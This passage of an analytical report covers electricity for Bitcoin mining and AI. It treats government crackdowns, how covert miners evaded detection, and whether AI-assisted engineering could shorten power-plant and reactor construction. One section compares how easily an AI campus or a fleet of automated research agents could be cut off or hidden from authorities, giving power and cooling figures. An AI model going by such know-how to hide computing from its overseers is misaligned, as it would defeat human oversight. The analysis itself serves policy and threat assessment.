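The survey, which covered almost half of the hashrate, supports the best estimate. It put electricity use at 138.2 terawatt-hours a year for June 2024, compared with 137.4 from the index. Both figures use the same hashrate, so their agreement supports only the estimate of energy per hash.

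Earlier versions of the Cambridge index were less accurate when mining was very profitable, because almost any old machine could then earn enough to cover its electricity bill. Neumueller (2023) explains in *Bitcoin electricity consumption* that the model gave these machines too much weight. Cambridge therefore lowered its 2021 estimate from 104.0 to 89.0 terawatt-hours.

The first two rows are other researchers' estimates, given in *Confronting the Carbon-footprint Challenge of Blockchain* (2022) and *Bitcoin's future carbon footprint* (2020). The 2019 figure is the Cambridge index's reading at its launch, reported in CoinGeek's *Cambridge index tracks Bitcoin energy consumption in real time*. The last row is a preliminary survey result from TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin Power Use Jumps 38% with Greener Energy Mix*.

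| Period | Terawatt-hours a year | Average power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.3–5.6 | 0.15–0.6 GW | Other researchers |
| 2018 | 46 | 5.3 GW | Other researchers |
| July 2019 | 53 | 6.1 GW | Cambridge index |
| 2021 | 89 | 10.2 GW | Cambridge index, revised |
| 2022 | 95.5 | 10.9 GW | Cambridge index, revised |
| 2023 | 120 | 13.7 GW | Cambridge index |
| June 2024 | 138 | 15.8 GW | Cambridge survey |
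| December 2024 | 183 | 20.9 GW | Cambridge index |
| December 2025 | About 190 | 21.7 GW | Cambridge survey, preliminary |

From July 2019 to December 2024, cryptocurrency mining's power use grew by about 26% a year. Miners added an average of 2.7 GW a year, about twice what OpenAI added in 2025, but that growth was spread across many companies in many countries. OpenAI's power use has roughly tripled every year, from a much smaller base.

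Power use can change much faster than this over a few months. Bitcoin's reward for each block halved in April 2024, as it does about every four years. The index fell from 180 terawatt-hours a year in March to 137 in June, a drop of almost 5 GW, and was back above 180 by December. Part of the drop may exist only in the model, which stops counting machines once they become unprofitable, whether or not their owners have unplugged them.

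### China's ban and the recovery

Before 2021, China had more cryptocurrency mining than any other country. Miners used coal power in Xinjiang and Inner Mongolia and, in the rainy season, surplus hydropower in Sichuan and Yunnan. Early in 2021, Inner Mongolia announced that it would close its mines to meet its energy targets. On May 21, a central government committee promised a national crackdown, which is why BNN Bloomberg (2024) dates the ban to that month. In June, authorities in Xinjiang, Qinghai, Yunnan and Sichuan ordered mines to close. Sichuan told power companies to cut off 26 suspected mines by June 20. In September, the central bank and other national agencies formalized the ban nationwide.

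The ban removed about half of the network's computing power, according to TheEnergyMag's *Public Miners Shed 21% of Bitcoin Hashrate as AI Revenue Accelerates*. The hashrate fell to a low of 57.5 million terahashes per second in June 2021 and had almost fully recovered by December.

Many machines went abroad. According to the Cambridge index, the US share of world mining rose from 3.4% in January 2020 to 37.8% two years later. But other countries didn't have room for all the machines at once, and Neumueller cites evidence that even new ones sat in warehouses for lack of hosting space. Operators had good reason to fill the space they had with their most efficient machines, which compute more hashes with the same power, so the network's power use may have recovered more slowly than its hashrate.

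Other machines stayed in China. Cambridge's map of mining locations, described in Cambridge Judge Business School's *A deep dive into Bitcoin's environmental impact*, showed no mining in China in July and August 2021, then more than a fifth of the world total in September. The share was still 21% in December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* (2026). Some Chinese mines probably never stopped and only hid their location for a while. If they all did stop in June, about two-fifths of the network's recovery took place in China, despite the ban.

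A 21% share of the network's average power for 2021 is about 2 GW. This figure is rough because the map relies on internet addresses, which miners can disguise, and because, as of its 2025 report, Cambridge had not updated the map since January 2022. Some covert miners spread their machines over several small sites or connected them directly to small dams, so that no single site stood out on the grid.

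### Kazakhstan and Iran

Kazakhstan borders Xinjiang and has cheap coal power, so it was a natural destination for Chinese machines. It had 13% of the world's mining in December 2021, or about 1.3 GW by the same calculation. The country's old power plants had little spare capacity, and shortages began that autumn. On January 24, 2022, the grid operator, KEGOC, cut off registered mines for the rest of the month. The next day, a grid failure blacked out much of southern Kazakhstan and its neighbors, so the grid evidently had problems besides mining.

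The government then closed more than 100 unregistered mines in early 2022 and seized equipment. A 2023 law introduced licenses and largely limited miners to surplus electricity, imported power or their own power plants. In Cambridge's 2024 survey, Kazakhstan had 2.6% of reported mining activity. Most respondents were American, so the true share was probably higher, but the drop from 13% suggests that rationing drove much of the industry out.

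Iran legalized mining in 2019 and required a license. Licensed miners paid far more for electricity than households and farms, whose power the state subsidizes, so many people mined illegally with subsidized power. In May 2021, when drought had reduced hydropower and cities were having blackouts, President Hassan Rouhani banned all mining until late September. He said that 85% of the country's mining was unlicensed. Another seasonal ban followed that winter.

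The utility could easily switch off the licensed mines because it knew where they were, but Rouhani said they made up only 15% of the industry. The state power company offered rewards to informants to find the rest, and seized machines. The high official tariff probably made unlicensed mines harder to find by giving miners a reason not to register.

### New York's moratorium and Canada's refusals

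New York and the Canadian provinces mostly blocked new mines and left existing ones running. Miners began seeking cheap power from New York's hydroelectric dam on the St. Lawrence River in 2017. In 2018 state regulators let municipal utilities charge miners a special rate, and some communities temporarily banned new mines.

In 2022 the state passed a two-year moratorium on air permits for fossil-fuel plants that supply miners on site, but miners could still buy power from the grid. A draft state report from May 2025 lists 11 operators with a yearly demand of 7.7 terawatt-hours, of which the grid supplied 6.1. Miners also planned to add about 790 MW of demand through 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

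In late 2022, the Canadian provinces of Manitoba and British Columbia each announced an 18-month pause on new grid connections for cryptocurrency miners. British Columbia's pause affected 21 projects that wanted a combined 1,403 MW. Conifex, a forestry company that planned to mine cryptocurrency, challenged the pause in court and lost in 2024. Quebec's state utility had already limited miners to a fixed block of power in 2018, after receiving far more requests than it could serve.

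These measures protected local grids but did little to slow mining worldwide, which used almost twice as much power at the end of 2024 as in 2022. Miners kept finding other places to operate, such as Ethiopia, which attracted them with electricity from its new dam on the Nile.

### Paying miners to switch off in Texas

Texas encouraged miners to set up there and paid them to stop mining during power shortages. By early 2024, ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, had enlisted large customers, many of them miners, to cut up to 1,530 MW at times of peak demand. Miners can also save money by shutting down when prices are high, or resell electricity they had bought in advance for less.

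Cryptocurrency miners can earn more from cutting their power use when electricity is scarce than from mining. The mining company Riot Platforms reported $31.7 million in power and demand-response credits for August 2023, during a heat wave, while the 333 bitcoins it mined that month were worth about $9 million. Critics object that miners profit from shortages while other customers pay more. Supporters reply that miners provide the grid with a large load that can be switched off quickly.

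Miners in the Cambridge survey reported cutting their electricity use by 888 gigawatt-hours in 2023. If they accounted for about half of the network's 120 terawatt-hours that year, the cut was about 1.5% of their consumption, six times the 0.25% in the Duke University estimate of spare grid capacity. Large computing sites can therefore make such cuts in practice, although a miner loses much less from an idle machine than an AI developer does.

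### How governments found hidden mines

| Method | What it reached | How miners got around it |
|---|---|---|
| Checking meters for high, constant use | Homes and factories with an unusual load | Splitting machines among several connections, or bypassing the meter |
| Cutting power at the substation | Large mines that the grid operator knew about | Using small dams or generators |
| Charging special tariffs | Licensed or openly declared mines | Mining without a license on subsidized power |
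| Seizing equipment | Sites that inspectors or informants had found | Moving the machines or buying new ones |
| Tracing internet addresses | The rough share of each country | Routing traffic through another country |

The U.S. government had trouble even listing the country's cryptocurrency mines. The U.S. Energy Information Administration identified 137 by early 2024 from company reports, news articles and letters to Congress. It knew the maximum power of only 101 of them, a combined 10,275 MW. The agency then ordered miners to answer a monthly survey, but miners went to court. It withdrew the order on March 1, 2024, and has not tried again.

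The problem was missing reports more than deliberate hiding. Any utility knows it is serving a 100 MW customer, even if it doesn't know what the customer's computers do. But a national authority that can't compel utilities or customers to answer may still be unable to calculate the total.

### How an AI site compares

The 101 mines averaged about 100 MW each. A 1 GW AI campus is ten times as large, and its cooling equipment is hard to disguise. A hostile government could cut it off about as easily as Kazakhstan's registered mines, which the grid operator KEGOC could disconnect with a single order.

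The campus also couldn't move as the miners did, because its chips need liquid cooling and fast links to one another, and few other sites have a spare gigawatt. At $5.45 per chip-hour, the owner would lose about $7.6 billion in rent if the chips sat in warehouses for six months, as some mining machines did in 2021.

Miners could also replace their machines more easily than an AI project could. China's ban did not stop its manufacturers from selling to miners abroad. A government could in principle have restricted the supply, because three manufacturers make more than 99% of mining hardware and Bitmain alone makes 82%. Advanced AI chips are scarcer, and the United States already restricts their export. If a government seized an AI project's campus, the project would struggle to buy another 320,000 chips.

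Automated researchers are a closer match for covert mining, because their copies can work far apart. Under the middle assumptions used earlier, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would fit on 42 racks drawing about 9 MW. The Cambridge estimate for China implies that mining using more than 200 times that much power continued there after the ban.

Each rack would still be harder to hide than a mining machine. It draws about 220 kilowatts, as much as 180 average American homes, and needs a correspondingly large cooling system. A project could use smaller servers, but eight GB300s with cooling still need about 25 kilowatts. Experiments would be harder to hide than agents. A project that needed 300 megawatts for experiments would have to hide more than 30 times as much load as its agents use, and the chips would need faster connections between them.

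Outsiders can also estimate the bitcoin network's total computing power every day from public data. Researchers could see that mining had recovered from China's ban before they knew where the machines were. No such data exists for AI, so researchers could not detect a hidden group of servers this way.

### From mining to AI

Some miners now earn more by renting their sites to AI companies than by mining. Core Scientific took in $136.7 million from hosting other companies' computers in the second quarter of 2026, almost five times its mining revenue. TeraWulf, which is building Anthropic's site in Hawesville, received $31.9 million from AI leases, or 71% of its total revenue.

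These cryptocurrency miners had grid connections before the AI boom made connections scarce. By early 2025, Core Scientific had agreed to provide about 590 MW of IT power at its sites to CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out AI chips. TeraWulf signed a 72.5 MW deal in December 2024 for its Lake Mariner mine in western New York, and was collecting rent on the first AI building there by the third quarter of 2025. Keel Infrastructure shut down all its US mines in the spring of 2026 to prepare for data centers. It is also planning a 96 MW AI site in Quebec, but has no AI revenue yet.

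By the rough estimate for PJM, a new 1 GW campus waits 19 to 43 months for full power, while the data center takes one or two years to build. If the wait and construction start at the same time, an existing connection saves between zero and about two and a half years. It helps most when a developer can build quickly in a region with long waits.

Changes in hashrate give a rough idea of how much power miners are giving up. Between the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the public mining companies that TheEnergyMag tracks, excluding the fast-growing Bitdeer, cut their combined hashrate by 21%. At the network's average efficiency, that is about 1.4 GW. Cango accounted for about 0.6 GW as it retired inefficient machines and moved to cheaper regions. The remaining 0.8 GW or so includes power that has gone to AI, sites awaiting conversion, and machines that were no longer profitable.

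In Cambridge's preliminary 2026 results, only about 10% of the mining companies surveyed had given any power to AI or similar computing, though more than 40% of the others were definitely exploring it. "Intent to look into it is not commitment to deploy," Neumueller said in a talk, according to TheEnergyMag. Capital cost was the biggest obstacle. A mine may also lack fiber, water for cooling, or a tenant whose finances satisfy lenders.

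Converting every US mine whose capacity the government knew in early 2024 to AI use would free about 10.3 GW, spread over 101 sites with different owners. That is roughly 40% of the power OpenAI would have needed to match the rest of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Some of the sites got their grid connections by agreeing to shut down at short notice. An AI tenant there would have to accept the same interruptions, install its own backup power, or ask the utility for firm service and wait for a new study.

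## Whether AI-directed engineering could shorten power plant construction

If an AI did design and paperwork ten times faster than people do, a 42-month gas project could take about 31 months. The saving would be much smaller if the developer had to wait for a turbine anyway. Bigger savings would have to come from factories, construction crews and regulators. China already builds reactors in about two-thirds of the global average time, so there is room to go faster even without AI.

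### Where the months go

LG&E and KU's *E.W. Brown NGCC Project Schedule* (2023) shows how the two Kentucky utilities planned a combined-cycle gas plant. They allowed 87 days to prepare the application for state approval, 90 days for the review and 33 more for the order. They allowed most of a year for the gas contract, partly overlapping with these steps. The schedule lists 1,962 days, or more than five years, for engineering, procurement and construction. An interviewee in Power Magazine said contractors can do that work in as little as 28 to 30 months, presumably if all the equipment arrives on time.

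The table gives rough figures in months for three kinds of project. Some stages overlap, so the total can be less than their sum.

| | Combined-cycle gas plant | Solar field with batteries | Nuclear reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and paperwork | 12 | 6 | 24 |
| Waiting on a decision | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Factory production | 36 for the turbine | 12 for the batteries | Mostly during site work |
| Site work | 13 after the turbine arrives | 12 | 62–108 |
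| Total | About 49 | About 24 | About 100–150 |

The design figures and the split of the solar schedule are assumptions. The gas total is based on Newkirk and colleagues' four-year estimate, which includes the wait for the turbine. If the turbine is ready when needed, they estimate 42 months, only two more than for a plant without steam equipment.

TVA, the federal power company, waited 16 months for a permit to build the reactor, from May 2025 to late September 2026, according to The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*. TVA needs another approval to operate the reactor.

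The wait for a transformer could badly delay solar construction. In Project Finance's *The Shift Back to Gas*, one panelist says the transformer that connects a solar and battery project to the grid takes 18 months to arrive. Another, who had just bought some large transformers, replies that his would take about 48 months and that the best case for smaller models is 30. An off-grid solar field that uses only direct current could avoid this wait, because transformers work only with alternating current.

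### How much a faster stage saves

If the stages follow one another, the total speed-up is:

Total speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the stages that are sped up, and s is how many times faster those stages become. This is Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

Suppose that design and paperwork take 12 of a gas plant's 42 months, and AI makes them ten times faster. They then take 1.2 months and the total falls to 31.2 months, so the project is only 1.35 times faster. Even if AI did them instantly, the other 30 months of work would remain.

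Halving the other 30 months would save more, cutting the total to 27 months with no change in the design stage. If the developer could do both, the plant would take about 16 months.

The formula overstates the savings when stages overlap. If the turbine takes 36 months to arrive, the developer can finish the design and get the permits while waiting for it. Designing the plant ten times faster would then save little time, perhaps a few weeks if it let the developer order the turbine sooner. Doing the remaining site work twice as fast would save about six months.

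### What China's builders have achieved without AI

China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar and 119 GW of wind, according to The Star's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows* (2026). The other 109 GW, from sources such as coal and gas, was about four times what OpenAI would have needed at the end of 2025 to match the rest of the world's AI computing.

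In May 2025, China added 93 GW of solar, or about 3 GW a day. A 1 GW off-grid campus in southern California would need about 6.8 GW of panels, which is little more than two days of China's additions. But China's crews were working on a huge number of sites at once, and many had started months earlier, so this rate doesn't mean that anyone could build the campus's solar field in two days.

They were also hurrying to finish by the end of May, because projects completed by then could still get a fixed price for their power, while later ones had to compete for contracts or find their own buyers. Patel's *Chart* (2026) reports that solar additions fell to 14 GW in June. China added about 124 GW in the first ten months of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026), compared with 253 GW in the same months of 2025.

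China's factories could still make the panels, and its exports were strong. Patel quotes a consultant who says developers and banks were still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed prices. Faster engineering would not have solved that problem, though an AI company with plenty of money might not have faced it.

Reactors allow a better comparison of individual projects. New Kerala (2026) cites an average construction time of six years in China and about nine years worldwide for 2012 to 2021. In 2025 China connected Zhangzhou 2 to the grid after 62 months, while India's Rajasthan 7 took 163. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) links China's shorter time to an active building program that builds standard designs in series. Crews can apply what they learned on one reactor to the next, and suppliers can keep making the same parts. China started nine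 of the world's 11 new reactors that year.

An AI could help another country copy some of China's approach. It could keep the design from changing during construction and give each crew detailed instructions based on earlier projects. But it couldn't create China's steady orders by itself, and a developer that wants one reactor quickly has no earlier units of its own to learn from.

### Test reactors built in less than a year

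The United States has recently built some very small reactors much faster. In 2025 President Trump set a target of at least three test reactors reaching criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) by July 4, 2026, and four did. Valar Atomics' chief executive says in a Department of Energy announcement that the company went from an empty site to criticality in nine months. Aalo Atomics broke ground in late August 2025 and reached criticality on July 4, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Aalo becomes 4th test reactor to reach criticality by July 4* (2026).

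Aalo's reactor was a full-scale but zero-power version of a planned 10 MW unit, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Aalo Atomics achieves criticality on July 4*. It sustained a chain reaction but generated no electricity. A 1 GW campus would need 100 of the planned units, plus spares. The companies also went through the Department of Energy, which wanted to meet the president's deadline, instead of getting a commercial license from the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator.

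The test reactors and xAI's Colossus 1, which the company says it built in 122 days, show that a small or improvised project can be built very quickly when the authorities want it to be. They are weaker evidence that a large power plant that has to run for decades could be built as quickly.

### AI and reactor licensing

A reactor license application runs to thousands of pages, so drafting one is a natural job for a language model. In early 2026 the startup Everstar used its AI tool, Gordian, to write a 208-page chapter of an NRC license application in about a day. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that a team would typically need four to six weeks, according to the Department of Energy. The comparison is with a typical project, because no human team wrote the same chapter for the test.

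Gordian worked from safety documents written by experts, who also gave it detailed instructions for each section. A reviewer found the result about as good as a normal first draft. The tool had trouble distinguishing a reactor's safety limits from its operating ranges. Operators can adjust a temperature within its operating range but must never let it go past the safety limit.

Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, tested a different tool at Idaho National Laboratory. The tool used GPT-4o, already an old model by then, to write one chapter about a hypothetical small gas-cooled reactor. Nuclear safety analysts estimated that starting from its draft would save about half the time of writing the chapter by hand, but they weren't timed doing either.

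The analysts also found serious mistakes. The draft described emergency cooling and boric acid systems that belong to other kinds of reactor, and gave a thermal power of 600 MW, although the test facility can only hold reactors of up to 20 MW. It also included some of the AI agents' conversation with one another. Sinha Roy and colleagues expect newer models to do better, and their comparison of individual sections supports this.

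The one-day draft and the 50% estimate are compatible. If a team normally spends a month writing a chapter and another month checking and correcting it, an AI that writes it in a day cuts the total by about half. Checking then becomes the slow part, at least until experts trust the model enough to check less.

Drafting applications faster doesn't speed up the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) review, and the queue could grow if more companies apply. The agency has lost some of its most experienced staff, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Reviewers could use AI too, but the NRC would have to decide how far to rely on it. The Department of Energy wants to set up a working group with the NRC on reviewers' use of AI.

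### Environmental reviews

Large federal projects may need an environmental impact statement, which usually takes two to four years, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024). The laboratory and OpenAI worked with 19 experts on a test called DraftNEPABench, which measures how well AI agents write parts of these statements. The agents could save 1 to 5 hours per subsection, or up to about 15% of the drafting time, according to a Department of Energy presentation.

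The 15% figure is the experts' estimate of a possible saving on sample tasks, not a measurement from a real review. OpenAI also sells the kind of agent being tested. Even if drafting took the whole two to four years, a 15% saving would shorten the review by only about four to seven months. The actual saving would be smaller, because agencies also have to do field surveys, consult other agencies and wait for public comments.

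### Grid studies at MISO and PJM

The largest reported time saving comes from MISO, whose engineers took nearly two years to study a large group of power plants. Software from Pearl Street Technologies reproduced the study in ten days with largely similar results, according to a letter by FERC commissioner David Rosner quoted in pv magazine USA's *Grid operator PJM enters collaboration to streamline interconnection applications* (2025).

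Rosner called it automation software, so it may have little to do with recent progress in AI. The comparison is probably also too favorable to the software, which repeated a study whose projects and data were already settled. The engineers had to collect the data and may have had to redo their work when projects dropped out. Even so, going from two years to ten days suggests that computers can do most of the calculations quickly.

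Google's work with PJM has no published time savings so far. In April 2025, PJM (2025) announced the project with Google and Tapestry, a grid software project from Google's parent company. One of their tools, HyperQ, helps check whether an application is complete, for example whether the developer has shown that it has financing. Latitude Media's *Tapestry is using AI to help PJM clear its interconnection backlog* reports the claim that AI can do this in a fraction of the time. Tapestry also wants to combine PJM's separate grid models so that engineers don't have to enter each change in all of them.

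PJM's *Transition Period Interconnection Studies Processing Time and Metrics* (2026) reports that, for one group of power plants, studies of their effect on the grid took an average of 120 days in the first round, 183 in the second and 152 in the third. Even if such tools made the calculations instant, they would save a power plant at most about 15 months. Withdrawals would still cause delays, because faster calculations wouldn't make developers decide sooner whether to drop out. The number of projects fell from 306 to 130 between the first and third rounds.

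A data center has less to gain, because if its utility met FERC's suggested limit of 60 to 90 days, instant calculations would save at most three months.

### Robots that install solar panels

A solar field is one of the easiest construction sites to automate, because crews repeat the same few movements on open ground millions of times. A few companies, including the US power company AES, have developed robots that lift panels into place. However, mounting panels faster shortens only one part of a project. If mounting took six of a solar field's 24 months and robots did it three times faster, the project would still take 20 months. Other crews or machines would have to drive the posts, lay the cables and install the batteries.

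Robots could matter more for a very large solar field than for a normal one, because there may not be enough workers near a 1 GW off-grid campus to install 31,000 panels a day. Robots that could work at night would help, as long as factories could deliver panels just as fast.

### The industrial explosion

The savings so far come from AI that mostly writes and calculates. Forethought's *The industrial explosion* argues that much more capable AI would transform physical production too, in three stages:

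1. AI directs human workers and makes them much more productive, raising physical output perhaps tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers. With current physical technology, robot factories could build a full copy of themselves about once a year.
3. Very small machines assemble products with atomic precision and multiply even faster.

An AI could plan the work on a construction site in far more detail than any human manager. It could watch every crew through cameras, order materials before they run out and tell an inexperienced electrician what to do next. Workers on large sites often wait for parts, instructions or another crew, so better coordination could shorten construction even if nobody worked faster.

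This kind of guidance might also be cheap. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* points out that AI is far cheaper than people at tasks it can do, such as transcription, and that the cost of a given level of ability is falling quickly. If so, a developer could give every worker the equivalent of a team of engineers.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger for physical industry than for software, because new software ideas may become harder to find, while a robot factory can keep growing by making more of what it already makes. They discuss doubling times of a week and the limits that natural resources could set.

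For a developer that needs power within three years, the first stage matters most. If the number of robot factories doubled every year, one factory would become only eight after three years. The developer would also have to get the first one built and supplied by ordinary means.

### Factories, crews and concrete

Tenfold productivity on the construction site would cut the time needed to complete a gas plant only from 49 months to about 37. The 13 months of work after the turbine arrives would shrink to about six weeks, but the developer would still wait 36 months for the turbine.

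Forethought would presumably answer that the turbine factories would speed up too. If GE Vernova raised its output from 20 GW a year to 200 GW, it could clear its 122 GW of orders and reservations in about seven months. Even if its output doubled every year from 20 GW, clearing them would take less than three years, compared with about six at a constant 20 GW a year.

But the factories would first need more furnaces, machine tools and blade castings. AI could find ways to scrap fewer blades, which would raise output without new equipment. Since one batch of blades can take more than a year to make, the AI would have to learn from very few full trials, or from computer models good enough to replace some of those trials.

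Some physical processes also limit how quickly a plant can be built. Concrete needs time to harden, and engineers commonly test its strength after 28 days. Operators have to run a new turbine or reactor at gradually higher power and check it at each level. An AI could schedule other work during these waiting periods, have workers assemble large modules elsewhere while the foundations harden, or choose faster-setting concrete. These methods can save months on a large project, but operators would still have to test the real machine before relying on it.

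It is less clear whether AI could ease a shortage of skilled labor. GridLab's *Gas Turbine Costs Report* (2025) cites an S&P Global finding that limited engineering, procurement and construction services are holding back turbine makers' expansion and lengthening projects. AI could take over much of the engineering and procurement. It could also help less experienced people do skilled work, though a utility or insurer might still require a certified welder for high-pressure pipes.

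Halving the time for site work seems plausible to me on this evidence, because Chinese reactors already take only a little more than half the world average time to build. Tenfold gains across a whole supply chain within a few years would far exceed anything builders have achieved.

### Deadlines that governments can change

Regulators set some of the longest waits and can shorten them quickly. In October 2026 the NRC limited contested hearings on license applications to 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on how complex the case is. Earlier hearings had often taken years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that hearings will now start while staff are still reviewing the application, so the agency expects them to finish no later than the review.

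The NRC will also let companies reuse test data from federal reactor programs, including the one that produced the July test reactors. FedScoop reports that opponents fear this could bypass independent civilian oversight. The NRC says it will still review each project independently.

These changes support Forethought's side of the argument because they show that a legal deadline isn't a physical limit. Governments may go much further if they think they are in a race. Davidson and MacAskill suggest that authoritarian governments might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. One plausible reason is that they can more easily override local objections.

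Skeptics can reply that people would still have to agree to shorter deadlines. Landowners can refuse to sell, neighbors can sue, and voters can elect politicians who promise a pause. If AI made large projects much faster, more people might oppose them at once. Quicker approval can also lead to mistakes, and one serious accident could slow every later project.

### What an AI could speed up without asking anyone

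A far more capable AI could do the developer's own work faster without needing new permission. It could design the plant, write the applications, search for suitable land and used turbines, and plan every week of construction in advance. It could simulate thousands of designs and choose one that needs fewer scarce parts. For instance, it might combine piston engines, batteries and solar panels instead of waiting for a large turbine.

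| Project | Original time | Time with ten-times-faster design and paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant with a 36-month turbine wait | 49 months | About 49 months |
| Gas plant if the turbine is ready when needed | 42 months | 31 months |
| Solar field with batteries | 24 months | 19 months |
| Nuclear reactor, at Zhangzhou 2's construction pace | 102 months | 80 months |

Everything else in the schedule needs someone's cooperation. A manufacturer has to sell the turbine, a contractor has to follow the AI's plan, and a regulator has to accept its calculations. A project can pay for much of that cooperation when the government doesn't object, but finishing the drawings early would help little if the project had lost its permits.

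The AI could save the most months on a reactor, because reactors need the most design and paperwork. Even then, the developer would wait more than six and a half years for its first electricity.
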